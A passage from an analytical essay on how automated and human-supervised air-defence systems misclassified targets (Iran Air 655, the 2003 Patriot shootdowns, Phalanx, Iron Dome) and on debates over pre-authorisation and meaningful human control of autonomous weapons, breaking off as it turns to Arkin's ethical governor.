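On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, killing three airmen. The captain of the Vincennes had under four minutes to decide, and the crew that fired on the Tornado had about one. Both had less time than the officers who judged the NORAD alarm of November 1979. In all three shootdowns, the aircraft had been misclassified before people decided, as a formally separate step, to fire.

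### A suspicious label from take-off

In 1988 the US Navy was escorting Kuwaiti tankers through the Persian Gulf, where Iran and Iraq were both attacking ships. After Iraq attacked USS Stark by mistake in May 1987, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement, which stressed that they did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them. A standing order for the area read, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

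Rear Admiral William Fogarty of US Central Command led the official inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988). The rules he quotes required a crew to positively identify an aircraft before declaring it hostile and firing on it, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Ships also had a separate instruction to label every track originating in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so an airliner leaving Iran was given a suspicious label based only on where it had taken off.

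Normal behavior would not necessarily remove the suspicion, because the orders warned that the most serious threat was a suicide attack, most likely from a craft that seemed to be operating normally until the last moment. Iran had also moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield, and intelligence reports warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend.

The cruiser Vincennes was already in a gun battle when the airliner appeared. Iranian small boats had fired on the cruiser's helicopter, and at 06:43 Greenwich time the Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery opened fire on the boats. Flight 655 took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule. As the airliner climbed, one of the cruiser's guns jammed. To aim the other, the ship turned at 30 knots, so hard that books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre,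 where the crew ran the fight.

### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

The Aegis combat system tracked the airliner from the runway until the missiles hit it. It did not identify types of aircraft, so people still had to judge that. Fogarty's team compared the system's data tapes with the crew's testimony and radio recordings.

| Greenwich time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or did |
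|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet | Labelled it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, about 4,000 feet | Sent the first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, civil transponder code | Reported a military code and an F-14 |
| 06:51 | 28 miles, about 7,000 feet | Told the task force commander they would fire at 20 miles |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Held fire and kept warning |
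| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Soon began reporting that it was descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, above 12,000 feet | The captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | Missile hit at 8 miles and 13,500 feet | |

The F-14 label came from a transponder reply. Flight 655 replied throughout with the code the control tower had assigned, in Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use. At 06:50 the crew member supervising identification reported a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Airbus had never delivered an airliner with a Mode II transponder.

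Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had attached another aircraft's reply to the airliner. He had selected the track as the airliner left the runway, but his display for transponder replies covered a fixed distance and did not follow the track automatically. He left it set on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. The weather that morning carried radio signals unusually far over the sea, so the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the airfield.

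The Aegis computer never attached a Mode II reply to the track. The tactical information coordinator queried the transponder again and received only Mode III, but he still reported an F-14 to other units. Another operator typed that label onto the large display in front of the captain, Will Rogers. One officer saw the aircraft climbing slowly, jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial air. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

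The altitude error came later. From about 15 miles, the coordinator repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his console showed it climbing. He was afraid that the gun battle had distracted his superiors, so he spoke at every gap on the internal voice circuit and was shouting by the end. Fogarty thought the coordinator might have read out ranges that others took for altitudes, or confused the two on his screen. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit what they expect.

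Rogers relied on a senior air warfare officer beside him, who accepted these reports without looking at his own console. The officer later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The large display Rogers was watching could not show altitude as it changed. Several crew members remembered seeing an altitude of about 7,800 feet, but the tapes show the aircraft at that height only 33 seconds after the missile hit, when it was falling.

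These mistakes also appeared in the first official account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially said the aircraft was diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its air corridor. The inquiry found that it was climbing, flying more slowly than Crowe had said and inside the corridor.

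### How the captain decided

On the Vincennes, the decision to respond depended on more than the F-14 label. Rogers had told the task force commander that he intended to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander, who had no live data link to check the identification, agreed but told Rogers to warn the aircraft first. At 20 miles Rogers waited, because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft to support the F-14 label.

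Rogers had little time left to wait. Iranian aircraft could carry Maverick missiles, which had a range of up to 13 miles, and his own defensive missiles became less effective within 10 miles. He later listed sixteen reasons for firing, including the recent F-14 flights, the aircraft's course, its silence, and the reports that it was descending and accelerating. Most of these reasons did little to distinguish a fighter from an airliner.

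When Rogers fired, the Vincennes was about a mile from the centre line of the airway to Dubai, so an airliner on that route would naturally head towards the ship. Flight 655 was a little over three miles from the centre line, within an airway that extended ten miles on each side. Rogers found the offset suspicious because he had seen other airliners keep close to the middle.

The warnings were meant to produce new evidence, but the lack of a reply was weak evidence. Five of the nine went out on a military distress frequency, which commercial aircraft would not answer, according to the briefing for newly arrived ships. Four went out on the civil distress frequency, the last of them from another frigate, USS Sides. Fogarty thought the airline pilots were probably not listening to it, because they were busy with the climb and had to talk to two control centres. The warnings also did not make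 clear which aircraft they were meant for.

An aircraft's silence after a warning can be weak evidence that it is hostile. Suppose, using invented figures, that the captain thinks an attacker and an airliner equally probable, and that 95% of attackers and 80% of climbing airliners would ignore a warning. Silence then raises the probability of an attacker from 50% to only about 54%, which is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80).

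Altitude can matter much more. Suppose that 90% of attackers would be descending at that distance and 90% of airliners would be climbing. A report of a climb then lowers the probability of an attacker from 50% to 10%, and a report of a descent raises it to 90%. Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful indicators for showing that an aircraft had no hostile intent. The crew reported the altitude wrongly after they had come to believe the aircraft was an F-14.

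The crew's recent experience may have made an airliner seem less likely than it was. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the area issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But more than a thousand commercial flights crossed the Gulf every week, so the challenged aircraft were not a representative sample of the traffic. Bandar Abbas had ten civilian flights scheduled for 3 July, at six departure times, compared with one F-14 patrol on each of the previous eight days. In the crew's defence, the patrols on the two previous days had begun at 07:00, close to the time the airliner took off, and Iranian fighters had flown during a naval battle in April.

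On USS Sides, about 18 miles away, the captain judged the same aircraft not to be a threat. He considered how close it would come to his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar signals from it and what earlier flights had done. He was therefore assessing what an F-14 could do as well as whether the aircraft was one. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not flying towards him. Two of his crew had also identified it as a probable pilgrimage flight from its transponder code and height. They said they had told the officer in charge of the watch, who did not remember being told.

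The American commanders who reviewed the case disagreed about which mistake mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the final report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, arguing that even without the F-14 label the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, a correct reading of the transponder might not have saved the airliner, because the default label was enough for Rogers to fire once the aircraft kept approaching without responding. Fogarty considered the firing reasonable on the information Rogers had, but concluded that Rogers might have held fire if he had relied only on Aegis data.

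### The Tornado that looked like a missile

In 2003, by contrast, a Patriot battery's software itself misclassified the aircraft. At 02:48 local time on 23 March, Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading directly for the battery. Such missiles home in on radar signals, so for a Patriot crew one is an attack on their own position. The crew fired, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

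*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) gives the RAF board of inquiry's findings. The Patriot software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a friendly transponder reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

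Two identification signals could have revealed the mistake, but neither worked. The battery's equipment for querying Mode 4, an encrypted signal, was operating, but the Tornado did not reply. The board concluded that the aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. The crew had checked their switches and had no reason to use the procedures for a failed transponder. The battery could not check Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, because it had not loaded the codes.

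The missing codes were probably connected with the battery's isolation. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning cut off from headquarters; the crew still launched the missile themselves. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft without a working transponder if they had been able to see the wider air picture.

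The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it had concentrated on generic threats rather than false alarms. The board found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so waiting would have been a useful check even without new information from other sources. But the crew could not have known this, and if the original classification had been right, a delay might have got them killed.

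The rules allowed the battery to fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, and the crew complied with them. The British board listed those rules among eight contributory factors because they did not prevent a crew from firing at a misclassified friendly aircraft. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), however, reports that Central Command officials attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew. Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who announced the findings to Parliament, said that the battery misidentified the Tornado "in following its self-defence rules of engagement", which does not separate the classification from the rule that applied to it.

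### The Hornet that two batteries reported

Ten days later, on 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down an F/A-18 near Karbala as it returned to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time a higher command centre made the decision to fire. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the centre, which gave the track the same label. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and judged that it was heading for the battery and the troops under its protection. The centre ordered two missiles launched.

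The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that one of the two aircraft was classified as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a tactical ballistic missile. The Hornet must therefore have been the one classified as a ballistic missile. Patriot's main task in the war was to protect troops from such missiles, so an aircraft classified as one fell within its mission. Neither the Post's account nor the Defense Science Board's summary gives the state of the Hornet's transponder, the operating mode of the batteries or how much time the crews had. Central Command's summary also did not explain how the operators had mistaken an aircraft for a much faster missile.

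Operators at all three places became more confident as their reports agreed. But if both batteries used the same kind of radar and software, the second report was weak confirmation, because both could make the same error, as in missile warning. The command centre apparently had no independent evidence that could have shown that the supposed missile was a Hornet.

### When the label is also the permission

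According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot had no assigned role in shooting down aircraft in this war. Its task was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. A crew that saw the Tornado as an unidentified aircraft would therefore have had no mission to attack it. When the software changed the label to "anti-radiation missile", the self-defence rule applied.

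A self-defence rule usually requires the operator to judge how the target is behaving. But an anti-radiation missile flying towards a radar is already an attack, so an operator who accepts that classification has also accepted that the condition for self-defence is met. Classification and response are formally separate decisions, but in practice the response is approved whenever the classification is accepted.

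The crew's query to the Tornado's transponder added no independent evidence, because the software had already used the missing reply as one of the characteristics from which it produced the label. The direction of flight also came from the same radar track. Nothing in the British board's account suggests that the crew had any evidence against the label when they fired, or any procedure that required them to look for it.

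Suppose the software wrongly labels one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, so there would be about four false labels. If the crews checked each label against independent evidence and caught nine out of ten errors, they could expect to fire on 0.4 friendly aircraft. If they checked only that the label was on the screen, they could expect to fire on about four, however many people approved the shot.

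The rate of one in 10,000 is hypothetical, but enemy missiles were rare in the war, and Patriot crews engaged only nine ballistic missiles. If the system had also mislabeled four friendly aircraft as missiles, they would have made up nearly a third of the thirteen targets labeled as missiles. The crews actually fired on two friendly aircraft as well as the nine missiles, so about 18% of those eleven targets were friendly.

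A separate decision about whether to respond can add something when it considers information that the classification leaves out. Central Command told Arms Control Today, for its article *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, that crews in the same war did not fire at six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land. Those objects were missiles, but the crews still had a reason to hold fire. The predicted point of impact gives no such reason when an anti-radiation missile is aimed at the battery, because the missile would hit the crew's own position.

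| | Iran Air 655 | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Unknown assumed enemy", then F-14 | Anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missile |
| Source of the error | Crew, against the computer's data | Software with broad criteria | Two batteries and a command centre |
| Ground for firing | Hostile intent | Self-defence | Defence against ballistic missiles |
| Who decided | Ship's captain, with his commander's agreement | Battery crew | Command centre |
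| Evidence added after the label | Radio silence, no radar signals, false reports of a descent | None in the board's account | A second battery's report |

Rogers used evidence that had played no part in labeling the aircraft an F-14, and one piece of it persuaded him to wait. But the most informative piece reached him through people who already thought they were watching a fighter. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no comparable source of information, so they could refuse to fire but had little evidence on which to base a refusal.

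### More operator control, or better identification

People drew opposite lessons from these failures. In 1988, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, citing leaked findings, reported that the sailors had misread good data. In 2005, SpaceNews reported that Patriot systems had too much autonomy and that their operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets.

The case for more operator control rests mainly on the work of the Defense Science Board, which found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. This design suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The board recommended more operator involvement in and control over the system's major actions, supported by new software, displays and training. The aim was to counter what researchers call automation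 bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

The Vincennes case is an objection to giving operators more control, because people controlled every important step there and introduced the errors themselves. A Patriot operator with a larger role but the same screen and the same minute to decide might also have approved the same shots. More control helps only if the operator can see why the software chose a label, can check it against another source, and has the time and permission to wait. The Defense Science Board seems to have recognised this, since it asked for new displays and training, but its published summary does not describe what they should show.

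The inquiries also contain evidence for the view that an operator's vigilance is a poor substitute for equipment that identifies friendly aircraft. The British board concluded that a working Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the aircraft's classification as a missile and the engagement. The Defense Science Board said that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had won support for a lasting fix. It also found that air defence systems could not reliably share and match their tracks, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

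Automation also did well at the task the Army designed it for. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was protecting. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the interceptions as successful and the ninth as probably successful. A slower procedure, with a long discussion of every classification, might have prevented the friendly losses but let a missile through.

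But better identification also has limits. The Defense Science Board estimated that, with about 60 Patriot units in the area, there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure could kill someone. Enemy aircraft can also imitate friendly ones. Fogarty reported that Iranian military aircraft used every transponder mode, including the one that airliners use, and sometimes followed commercial routes, so a crew that treated every civil code as proof that an aircraft was harmless would be easy to deceive.

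The Defense Science Board recommended both kinds of improvement, and the evidence supports both. Better identification reduces false labels, and a crew with independent information can catch some of those that remain. The Patriot cases do not support the assumption that a person has control just because they must agree before the system fires. They also need a way to discover that the label is wrong.

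### What the armed forces changed

Fogarty recommended leaving the rules of engagement unchanged. He proposed that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large display, make the transponder query follow the selected track, and train crews with target drones that fly like airliners. Crist said he would correct the instruction that labelled all tracks from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", which addressed the classification more directly than any change to the display. The task force also issued revised radio warnings.

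*Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. Nobody was disciplined. Crist had censured one person, whose name is withheld in the published report, but Carlucci ordered him to withdraw the censure.

After the loss of the Tornado, the British board made twelve recommendations, including research into transponder failures and closer coordination between airspace planners and those running operations. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should test its transponder with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit should warn of every kind of transponder failure. In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence said it was carrying out the recommendations. These measures make friendly aircraft easier to recognise, but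 they do not change the self-defence rule.

The Defense Science Board wanted safe return corridors for friendly aircraft as well as repairs to Mode 4. It expected the Army to make the larger changes to Patriot while gradually merging it with a newer system, MEADS. The programme then planned to complete the merger around 2015. The Board also expected future wars to require Patriot to fight aircraft and missiles at the same time. A crew with both tasks could no longer rule out firing just because the software had correctly recognised a target as an aircraft. It would also have to establish whose aircraft it was.

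## Phalanx and Iron Dome: permission to fire given before the threat appears

The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute, and a warship's crew under missile attack may have less. If the ship's radar first detects a wave-skimming missile 15 miles away, the missile will arrive in about 80 seconds at just below the speed of sound, or about 35 seconds at twice the speed of sound. Navies therefore rely on pre-authorisation. The best-known example is Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that the US Navy first installed on a ship in 1980.

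### Phalanx, from search to cease-fire

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* lists what the gun does automatically: search, detection, threat evaluation, acquisition, tracking, firing, target destruction, kill assessment and cease-fire. Other weapons usually split this work among separate systems, which leaves more points where a person can step in.

In automatic mode, Phalanx's search radar scans the surroundings, and software evaluates what it detects. If the software classifies an object as a threat, a second radar tracks it and the gun opens fire once the object is in range. The tracking radar also follows the outgoing rounds, so the computer can measure how far they miss and correct the aim. When the software no longer classifies the target as a threat, the gun stops firing and the system resumes searching. At 4,500 rounds a minute, the rate given in the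 U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), the 1,550 rounds in the magazine last about 21 seconds.

Phalanx's threat evaluation depends more on an object's movement than on its identity. According to published accounts, the software checks, for example, whether the object is approaching, whether its speed is within set limits and whether it could still turn to hit the ship. The gun also reportedly does not use identification friend or foe (IFF). The exact criteria are not public, but a friendly jet flying fast and low towards the ship could probably meet them.

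Phalanx also has a manual mode, in which the software does everything up to a "recommend fire" signal and an operator then fires. The classification works the same way in both modes. In automatic mode, the crew authorises fire in advance instead of ratifying each recommendation, though they can still veto by overriding the gun and disengaging a target. They have little time to do so, because Phalanx engages in roughly the last mile or two, which a missile just below the speed of sound crosses in five to ten seconds.

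### What the crew decides beforehand

The crew decides when to put the gun in automatic mode, which sector it covers and when to hold fire, for example while a helicopter is landing. (US policy exempts some crew-supervised defences of this kind from the senior review it requires for other autonomous weapons.) Navies do not publish their detailed instructions to crews, but several accidents show how important those instructions are.

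When Iraqi missiles hit USS Stark in 1987 and killed 37 sailors, the ship's Phalanx was on standby, and the crew had not given it permission to fire in time. In a 1996 exercise, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 that was towing a practice target. Both airmen ejected and survived. Investigators found that an officer had given the order to fire too early, before the aircraft was out of the gun's reach.

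The third accident is harder to blame on timing. In February 1991 an Iraqi missile flew towards the battleship USS Missouri, which released chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that confuses radar. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff, and several rounds struck the Missouri. Automatic mode was a reasonable choice during a missile attack, but the Jarrett's crew had given permission to fire without another ship's chaff in mind.

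Governments disagree about whether guns like Phalanx select their own targets. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) reports a 2018 British statement that such systems detect targets from parameters a controller has specified, but cannot both detect and select a target by their own reasoning. The U.S. Navy describes Phalanx as autonomously performing every function from search to kill assessment. Both descriptions fit the same gun because "select" can mean choosing a kind of object, which the crew does, or choosing a particular object, which the software does.

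### Iron Dome: a rocket that is not worth intercepting

Israel's Iron Dome, in service since 2011, defends towns and bases against rockets and shells. Its radar detects a launch and tracks the rocket, and its control system calculates where the rocket will land. A battery fires an interceptor only if that point is in an area it is protecting. Identifying a rocket is therefore separate from deciding whether to intercept it, and the decision is often not to. By the Israeli military's count, militants in Gaza fired 1,506 rockets in eight days of November 2012, of which Iron Dome intercepted 421 and 875 fell in open areas. Some of the 875 were probably out of the batteries' reach, so the number of decisions to hold fire was probably lower.

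The second question involves a probability and a judgement of value. Suppose the system predicts that a rocket will land 300 metres outside a town, with a typical error of 200 metres. The chance that it hits the town is then about 7%. If a hit would cost 50 units of harm and an interceptor costs 1, interception is worthwhile whenever the chance exceeds 1/50, or 2%, so the battery should fire. If interceptors run short and the commander values each one at 5, the threshold rises to 10% and the battery should let the rocket fall. The classification and the prediction are the same in both cases. (The figures are invented, and they assume that an interceptor always works.)

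Somebody also has to decide which places to protect. In 2014, residents of Bedouin villages that the Israeli state does not recognise asked the High Court for protection from rockets, arguing that Iron Dome treated their villages as open ground. If they were right, even perfect classification and prediction of the landing point would not have helped them, because the map of protected areas left out their villages.

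Public accounts differ on what the operators approve. Some describe a soldier who authorises each launch within seconds, and others describe a mode in which the system launches by itself while the crew supervises. Both modes may exist, and it is unclear which crews use during a heavy attack. Even an operator who approves every launch has no obvious way to check the predicted landing point in the time available, but could still notice things the prediction leaves out, such as a friendly aircraft nearby.

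### Whether the decision has moved or disappeared

Supporters of pre-authorisation argue that a human still makes the decision, but earlier. Work (2021), a former US deputy secretary of defence, proposed in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that the standard of human judgement is met as long as the engagement belongs to a sequence "tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack". After that decision, the weapon may detect, classify and engage targets on its own within legal, geographical and time limits.

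Part of Work's case against requiring operators to supervise each munition is practical. One American bomb releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles, and each finds its own target within seconds. Supervising them individually would take 40 operators. Work fears that requiring this would push commanders towards unguided weapons, which kill more bystanders.

The argument also depends on which steps count as part of the "loop" that a person is supposed to be in. An article in the journal Providence uses the example of the AMRAAM, a radar-guided air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. A fighter pilot finds a track on the aircraft's radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a chosen volume of sky, switches on its own radar, picks up the track and calculates how to intercept it. The pilot is in the loop if it includes the release, but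 not if it covers only the final interception.

However, almost any system can be said to have a person in the loop if the loop is defined widely enough, and the person in Phalanx's loop makes fewer of the judgments. The AMRAAM pilot has classified a particular aircraft as hostile. The officer who switches Phalanx to automatic also makes a deliberate decision, but does so without classifying a target, because none has appeared yet.

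| Weapon | What people fix beforehand | What the machine settles later | Who picks the particular target |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMRAAM missile | One hostile track | The course to it | The pilot |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | When and in which sector it may fire | Whether an object is a threat, when to fire and stop | The software, subject to the crew's override |
| Harpy drone | Search area and a library of radar signals | Which radar to attack | The software |

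The Harpy is an Israeli drone that circles over an area, listens for radar signals and dives on the source of any that match its library of hostile air defences. Nobody needs to know beforehand where the radars are.

### Verifying a target that nobody has seen

Sari, a professor of international law, divides the legal duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, judging the target's legal character, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one those judgements concern. He calls the last part individuation. Rocket launchers, for example, are military objectives as a class, but that does not establish whether an object detected by a sensor is a launcher or a lorry.

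Operators of a Harpy decide before launch whether hostile radars are lawful targets and how closely a signal must match. The drone then detects signals, checks them for a match and confirms the individual target. Sari concludes that nobody can fully meet the duty to verify at activation, because there is not yet an object to verify. The same applies to proportionality, which also depends on the actual target.

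The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that machines cannot make legal determinations, so people must assess at activation whether every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and period of use. Sari replies that this position, applied consistently, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim. He sees nothing in the Protocol that prevents a machine from doing part of the verification, provided it does so well enough. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target may still require a person to take part if they could do so with more confidence, unless the delay would do too much harm.

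The dispute matters little when missiles are the only fast objects approaching a ship, because verifying the class of target in advance is then almost the same as verifying each target. The ICRC asks for limits on targets, area and duration to bring other uses closer to this situation.

Sari describes three ways to handle proportionality after activation. The weapon can send what it senses to a person, which slows it down. Software could make the assessment, but this is beyond current systems. Or the designers can program the weapon to break off whenever civilians might be at risk, which severely limits its usefulness. Iron Dome's landing prediction automates part of the response decision but faces only part of this difficulty, because it estimates the harm a rocket would do and not the harm from an attack on people.

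### Extending a person's will

Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even if nobody can call it back. Control depends on whether the system is "will-extending" or "will-offloading". A will-extending system carries out an aim that a person has formed, within limits that the person understands. With a will-offloading system, the person adopts the machine's judgement. Wood's main example of will-offloading is software that recommends targets, when the people approving them simply defer to it. On this view, an operator who approves every strike may have less control than one who approves none but has planned the mission carefully.

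Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules the weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. Control belongs in the policy loop, because requiring direct control over each attack would rule out many anti-missile defences that few people object to.

Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration to tell tanks from cars, but can't tell them from bulldozers. A competent commander would keep it away from building sites and farms, or use it at night, when tanks are still in the field but farmers have gone home. The commander could also require a match from an additional sensor or raise the confidence threshold. Each restriction removes some of the possible mistakes before launch.

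If the weapon nevertheless hits a bulldozer, Wood holds that it was still under meaningful control, because the commander knew of the risk and accepted it. On this view, someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air also controls the rifle, but negligently. This is a defensible account of who is responsible, but a weaker account of how people are protected, since a weapon can be under meaningful control in Wood's sense and still kill the bulldozer's driver. Most of the protection comes from Wood's further requirement that the user be able to reasonably foresee what the weapon will do. Whether the user can do so depends on facts about the place as well as the user's competence.

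### When the surroundings change after activation

Pre-authorisation works best when the targets are few, distinctive and uncrewed, and when civilians are absent. Work gives an example that meets all of these conditions except that the targets had crews. CAPTOR, an American Cold War mine, lay in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. It ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were, so almost nothing else could be mistaken for a target.

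The LOCAAS, a small American flying weapon, was meant to hunt missile launchers on land. It could search 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its library of targets. The US military tested it successfully but never fielded it, because defence leaders feared that the risk of hitting the wrong object would grow with the search area and the length of the mission. A data link to an operator could have reduced that risk, but it would have added cost and given an enemy something to attack.

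A rough calculation supports the worry. Suppose there are five civilian lorries per square mile, so 310 in the search area, and the software mistakes one lorry in 1,000 for a launcher. If it examines them all, the chance of at least one false match is about 27%. If the search lasts long enough for another 310 lorries to drive in, the chance rises to about 46%, even though the software's error rate hasn't changed. A commander who approved the mission based on the first figure has in effect approved a mission with a much higher risk.

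Time matters even when the sensor makes no mistake. Sari cites a report that the Harpy can search for two and a half hours, long enough for a lorry at 40 miles an hour to travel 100 miles. The Harpy breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting. But if the enemy parks a radar beside a hospital and leaves it on, nothing in the signal reveals the hospital. The match is still correct, but the grounds for responding no longer hold because the surroundings have changed.

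Commanders can therefore exercise judgement by setting limits, but only over what they can predict. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* lists geographical areas, categories of military objective and time limits among their main tools, and suggests that these can matter more than an operator's last-minute intervention. It also warns that commanders rarely know fully how a system will perform or how the environment may change, and that no testing can predict every outcome, particularly against an enemy who adapts.

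A ship's crew has an advantage here because it stays near the gun and can withdraw permission to fire when a friendly aircraft approaches. According to Work, Patriot and Aegis can also return quickly to human control, which he considers especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby. The 2003 shootdowns show the limit of this safeguard, since a crew has no reason to intervene if it doesn't know the aircraft is friendly.

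The class of permitted targets can also grow. The current version of Phalanx adds an optical sensor for use against small boats, helicopters and drones. Boats and helicopters carry people, and a fast boat near a harbour may belong to a fisherman. The U.S. Navy describes automatic engagement specifically for anti-ship missiles and high-speed aircraft, so it is unclear how far the gun may fire at boats automatically. If it can, the reasons for trusting it against missiles do not necessarily apply to boats.

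### Weapons control statuses for autonomous weapons

In an opinion piece for Blaze Media (2026), Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative American think tank, proposes governing autonomous weapons with the weapons control statuses that air defence crews already use: free, tight and hold. The most permissive statuses would be available only where targets are easy to tell from bystanders. A commander could set an autonomous weapon to free or tight in a declared war zone in the Taiwan Strait, where there is little civilian traffic and warships are large and distinctive. In the centre of Tehran, where fighters and civilians share the streets, he argues that the status should be hold and a person should authorise each engagement.

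Because a status is an order from a named commander, the proposal would let an investigator establish who permitted what. It would also let that permission vary by place instead of applying one rule to a weapon everywhere.

But tight and free both depend on reliable classification, since tight permits fire only at targets labelled hostile and free permits fire at anything not labelled friendly. Suppose there are 20 enemy warships, 10 friendly ships and 70 merchant ships in the strait. The software labels 2% of the harmless ships as hostile and fails to recognise 2% of the friendly ones. Under tight, an average of 1.6 harmless ships would wrongly become permitted targets. Under free, an average of 0.2 friendly ships would, along with all 70 merchant ships, since none of those is friendly in the military sense. The law would still protect the merchant ships, but the weapon would need some further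 check to avoid attacking them.

Without the merchant ships, the expected number of errors falls to 0.2 under either status. Most of the safety in Thibeau's example therefore depends on the assumption that civilian traffic has left. In peacetime the strait is one of the world's busiest shipping routes, so someone would have to confirm that it was empty and keep checking.

Hold also has a gap, because it still permits self-defence. Thibeau's Tehran example mentions only that a person must authorise each engagement. If the weapon kept a right to defend itself or nearby troops, its software would have to recognise an attack, and a false label could lead it to fire even under the strictest status. A false label led the Patriot crew to fire on the Tornado under a self-defence rule. Designers could close the gap by removing self-defence from the machine's permissions, but some weapons, and perhaps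 the troops beside them, would then be lost to real attacks.

A change of status also has to reach the weapon. If a ferry enters the strait and the commander changes the status from free to hold, a drone whose radio the enemy has jammed will keep operating under the old order. Its designers could make the permission expire after ten minutes unless the commander renews it. A jammed drone would then stop attacking, which would protect the ferry but also give the enemy an easy way to disarm the drone.

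## Software that checks the rules of engagement before force is allowed

A weapons control status is a single setting, but rules of engagement can contain many conditions about places, targets and bystanders. Between 2007 and 2009, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed software to check such conditions before a robot fires. He called it an ethical governor, after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. In his 2007 report, he described these first steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision". Schneier (2008) reproduced the passage in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*.

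The governor is meant for robots with lethal autonomy. In a paper for the United Nations, Arkin defines lethal autonomy as the ability to attack a selected target without a person initiating or confirming the choice of target or the attack. A person still assigns the mission, but the governor does the checking that an operator would do under ratification.

### Prohibitions and obligations

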